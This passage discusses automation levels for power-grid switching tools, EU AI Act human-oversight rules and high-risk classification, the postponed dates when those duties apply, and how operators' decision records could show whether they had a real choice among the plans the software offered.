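The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) divides AI into three levels according to how people and software share the work. Level 1 software assists a person, for example by helping them select an action. At level 2, the person and the software work as a team, through either cooperation or collaboration. In cooperation, the software carries out agreed tasks towards the person's goal. In collaboration, both work towards a shared goal and can redistribute the tasks as they go. At level 3, the software decides and acts, and a person can override it except at the very top of the scale.

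The scale gives a rough comparison, though it was not written for power grids. GridOptions fits level 1. The two-way interface that Koster proposes would move towards level 2, and the Optimizer resembles level 3.

Railways are considering a similar range. In the most automated form that Mussi and colleagues describe, software monitors the trains, detects problems, and reschedules the traffic itself. Supervisors review its performance and adjust settings such as which trains have priority and how long a delay must be before the software acts. In the joint form, the dispatcher and the software both propose and check solutions, and the dispatcher can use information that the software lacks.

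A level of automation describes who selects and carries out an action, but not who set the objectives. A rail supervisor who can change an automatic system's priorities may have more influence over the trade-offs than a grid operator who can only accept or reject a single recommended plan.

Supporters of automation mainly cite its speed and consistency. According to Steiner, Swissgrid holds that real-time operation is too complex for people to analyse and that manual decisions cannot guarantee the lowest cost. Automation also frees operators from routine work. When a system is reliable, requiring a person to approve every action may only add delay and mistakes.

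Those who want operators to keep the decision argue that people are responsible for the outcome and that the software lacks relevant information. Bessa, in *AINETUS*, a 2026 presentation on open-source AI assistants for infrastructure, writes that humans remain accountable even though AI is increasingly essential for support. Mussi and colleagues add that systems must preserve people's skills and give them meaningful tasks and some autonomy. An operator who has only watched a screen for a year may be slow to take over when the automation fails, which is likely to happen in difficult conditions.

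The two sides disagree less than it seems, because their best examples concern different decisions. The case for automation is strongest for frequent decisions with one clear objective and quick feedback. There is more reason to leave the choice to the operator when objectives conflict, the company has not settled their relative importance, and the operator can learn something new from a phone call. Day-ahead switching meets all three conditions. Accountability alone is a weaker argument for leaving the choice to operators because, as Koster warned, they can be held accountable without having real control.

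### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" AI systems, including human oversight. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. The people responsible for oversight must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

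- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

These duties protect the operator's power to refuse. They do not require the software to offer more than one option or explain what it left out, so a tool that recommends a single plan with a button to reject it could comply. The stated aim of oversight is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which a company could do without letting operators decide the trade-off between cost and switching.

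The duty on over-reliance requires only awareness, which may not be enough. The pilots who chose Hanover without thinking about the traffic had received a general warning about what the software left out.

A grid is harder to stop in a safe state than a factory machine. If an operator halts a switching policy at noon, the couplers it has opened stay open, and that topology may overload a line by evening. The designer therefore has to provide a fallback, such as a tested sequence for returning to the reference topology, and somebody must still know how to carry it out.

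#### Does Article 14 cover a planning tool?

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, and many planning tools may not qualify as high-risk. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the European Commission's draft guidelines, lists three conditions for an infrastructure system to qualify. The provider must intend the system as a safety component. The system must help to run road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or a network that supplies electricity, gas, heating or water. The organisation using it must also be a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU directive.

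The difficult condition is whether a system counts as a safety component. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, a component has a safety function if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property. Systems used only for non-safety aspects of tasks such as performance optimisation or user assistance do not qualify. But a system qualifies, whatever its purpose, if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety.

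A grid company could argue either way about whether a tool like GridOptions only supports the operator's decisions. The tool optimises switching, and an operator checks and carries out every plan, which suggests that it does. But the purpose of switching is to prevent overloads, and a wrong loading figure could lead an operator to choose a dangerous topology.

The European Commission's draft examples mostly support the first reading. In one, software warns a grid control centre of a likely outage so that the operator can switch loads. The draft does not treat this software as high-risk, because it only adds to the operator's options and is one safeguard among several. Even forecasts of grid imbalances that could affect stability are not classed as high-risk, because they have no direct link to harm.

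Another pair of examples, both about software that detects anomalies in grid operating data, shows how fine the line is. According to McCann FitzGerald, the software is high-risk when it monitors critical functions such as load distribution or grid stability. But the Commission's examples exclude it from the high-risk category when operators check the anomalies and the software only informs their decisions. A control room could plausibly describe the same program in both ways. Cuatrecasas, another law firm, also notes that under the draft, human involvement does not rule out a high-risk classification.

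On this reasoning, GridOptions probably falls outside the high-risk class as long as separate security checks would catch a bad plan. The case for exclusion would be weaker for a policy that switches couplers by itself, because a malfunction could overload a line before anyone intervened. Both conclusions are tentative because the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

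A tool may fall under the Act even if it uses no machine learning. The 2026 amendment's categories for the bodies that assess AI systems include one for AI "based on search and optimisation", which would describe the first version of GridOptions well.

The AI Act's list of infrastructure uses does not include railways or air traffic, but their AI systems may be high-risk as parts of regulated products. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, apply to aviation indirectly, because the Commission must take them into account when it adopts certain aviation rules on AI safety components.

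#### When the duties start

The amendment postponed the duties, which were due to apply to infrastructure uses from 2 August 2026. The new dates are:

| Date | Systems |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Listed high-risk uses, including critical infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk systems that are regulated products or safety components of them |
| 2 August 2030 | Final date for high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities, including older ones |

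High-risk systems in service before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly on or after that date. A grid tool in use by November 2027 could therefore stay outside the duties for years, even if it counts as high-risk. Updating its list of plans each month would probably not change that, but rebuilding the tool around a trained policy might. Public authorities are subject to a separate rule, so a state-owned grid company would have to establish whether it is one.

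Whatever the risk class of the system, companies that provide or use AI must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, although they do not have to guarantee any particular level. For operators, a useful course would cover the choices built into their own tool, such as why it never proposes redispatch.

### Records that show a real choice

Neither a list of plans nor an override button proves that an operator had a real choice. An outsider, such as an investigator after a power cut, would need a record of what was on the screen and what was missing from it. A fictitious record for one evening might look like this:

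| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Settings | Forecast from 18:00, software version, at most three open couplers, exact search |
| Shown at 19:02 | A (118%), B (103%), C (97%), sorted by switching actions |
| Omitted | D (substation under maintenance), E (dominated by C), 14 plans that failed the AC check |
| Opened | Failure results for B and C, substation drawing for C |
| Chosen at 19:11 | C |
| Reason | "Solar forecast too low two days running, want to stay under 100" |
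| Result | Highest N-1 loading 99%, no changes during the day |

The software can automatically save everything about a choice except the operator's reason for it. The interface that Bessa presents already keeps a history of events for analysis and shows suggestions that operators can adopt. To document a choice, such a history would also have to include the omitted plans and the settings.

An investigator could first use this record to check how many acceptable plans the operator had. If the company strictly enforces a 100% limit, only plan C was acceptable, and the list of three gave the operator no choice. If it allows 103% for a few hours, two plans were acceptable, and the operator gave a sensible reason for preferring the one with the wider margin.

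The investigator could also repeat the computation to see whether the software should have shown something else. This works only if the company has kept the forecast, the grid model and the software version. For an evolutionary search, it must also have kept the random starting values, because a run with different values could produce different plans.

Patterns over many evenings are more informative than a single record. Suppose operators chose a plan on 200 evenings in a year, but had two or more acceptable plans on only 80 of them. If they took the top row on 76 of those 80, they may have been approving whatever came first, or the sorting may have matched their priorities. The company could test this by changing the sorting for a few months. If operators still took the top row almost every time, even though it now held a different kind of plan, the display order was probably determining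 much of their choice.

Records have limits. Nine minutes between display and choice could mean careful comparison or a long phone call. A reason written after the event may be an excuse, so the operator should enter a brief one when choosing. Operators would mostly enter meaningless answers in a compulsory form with ten boxes. They also need a way to record that they rejected every plan, because otherwise the record would suggest that at least one plan was good enough.

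If managers consult the records of operators' decisions only to find someone to blame, operators will tend to choose the plan that is easiest to defend, and the records will reflect their real judgment less accurately. But a full record can protect an operator, for example by showing that the software had left out the only safe plan.

A log of an automatic system's actions would omit the most important choice, which is the policy people approved before the system started. The company should record who approved that policy, which alternatives they compared, how each performed in tests, and when operators should switch the system off. It should then log every override and the reason for it. If a year passes without an override, somebody should check whether operators agreed with the system or had stopped monitoring it.
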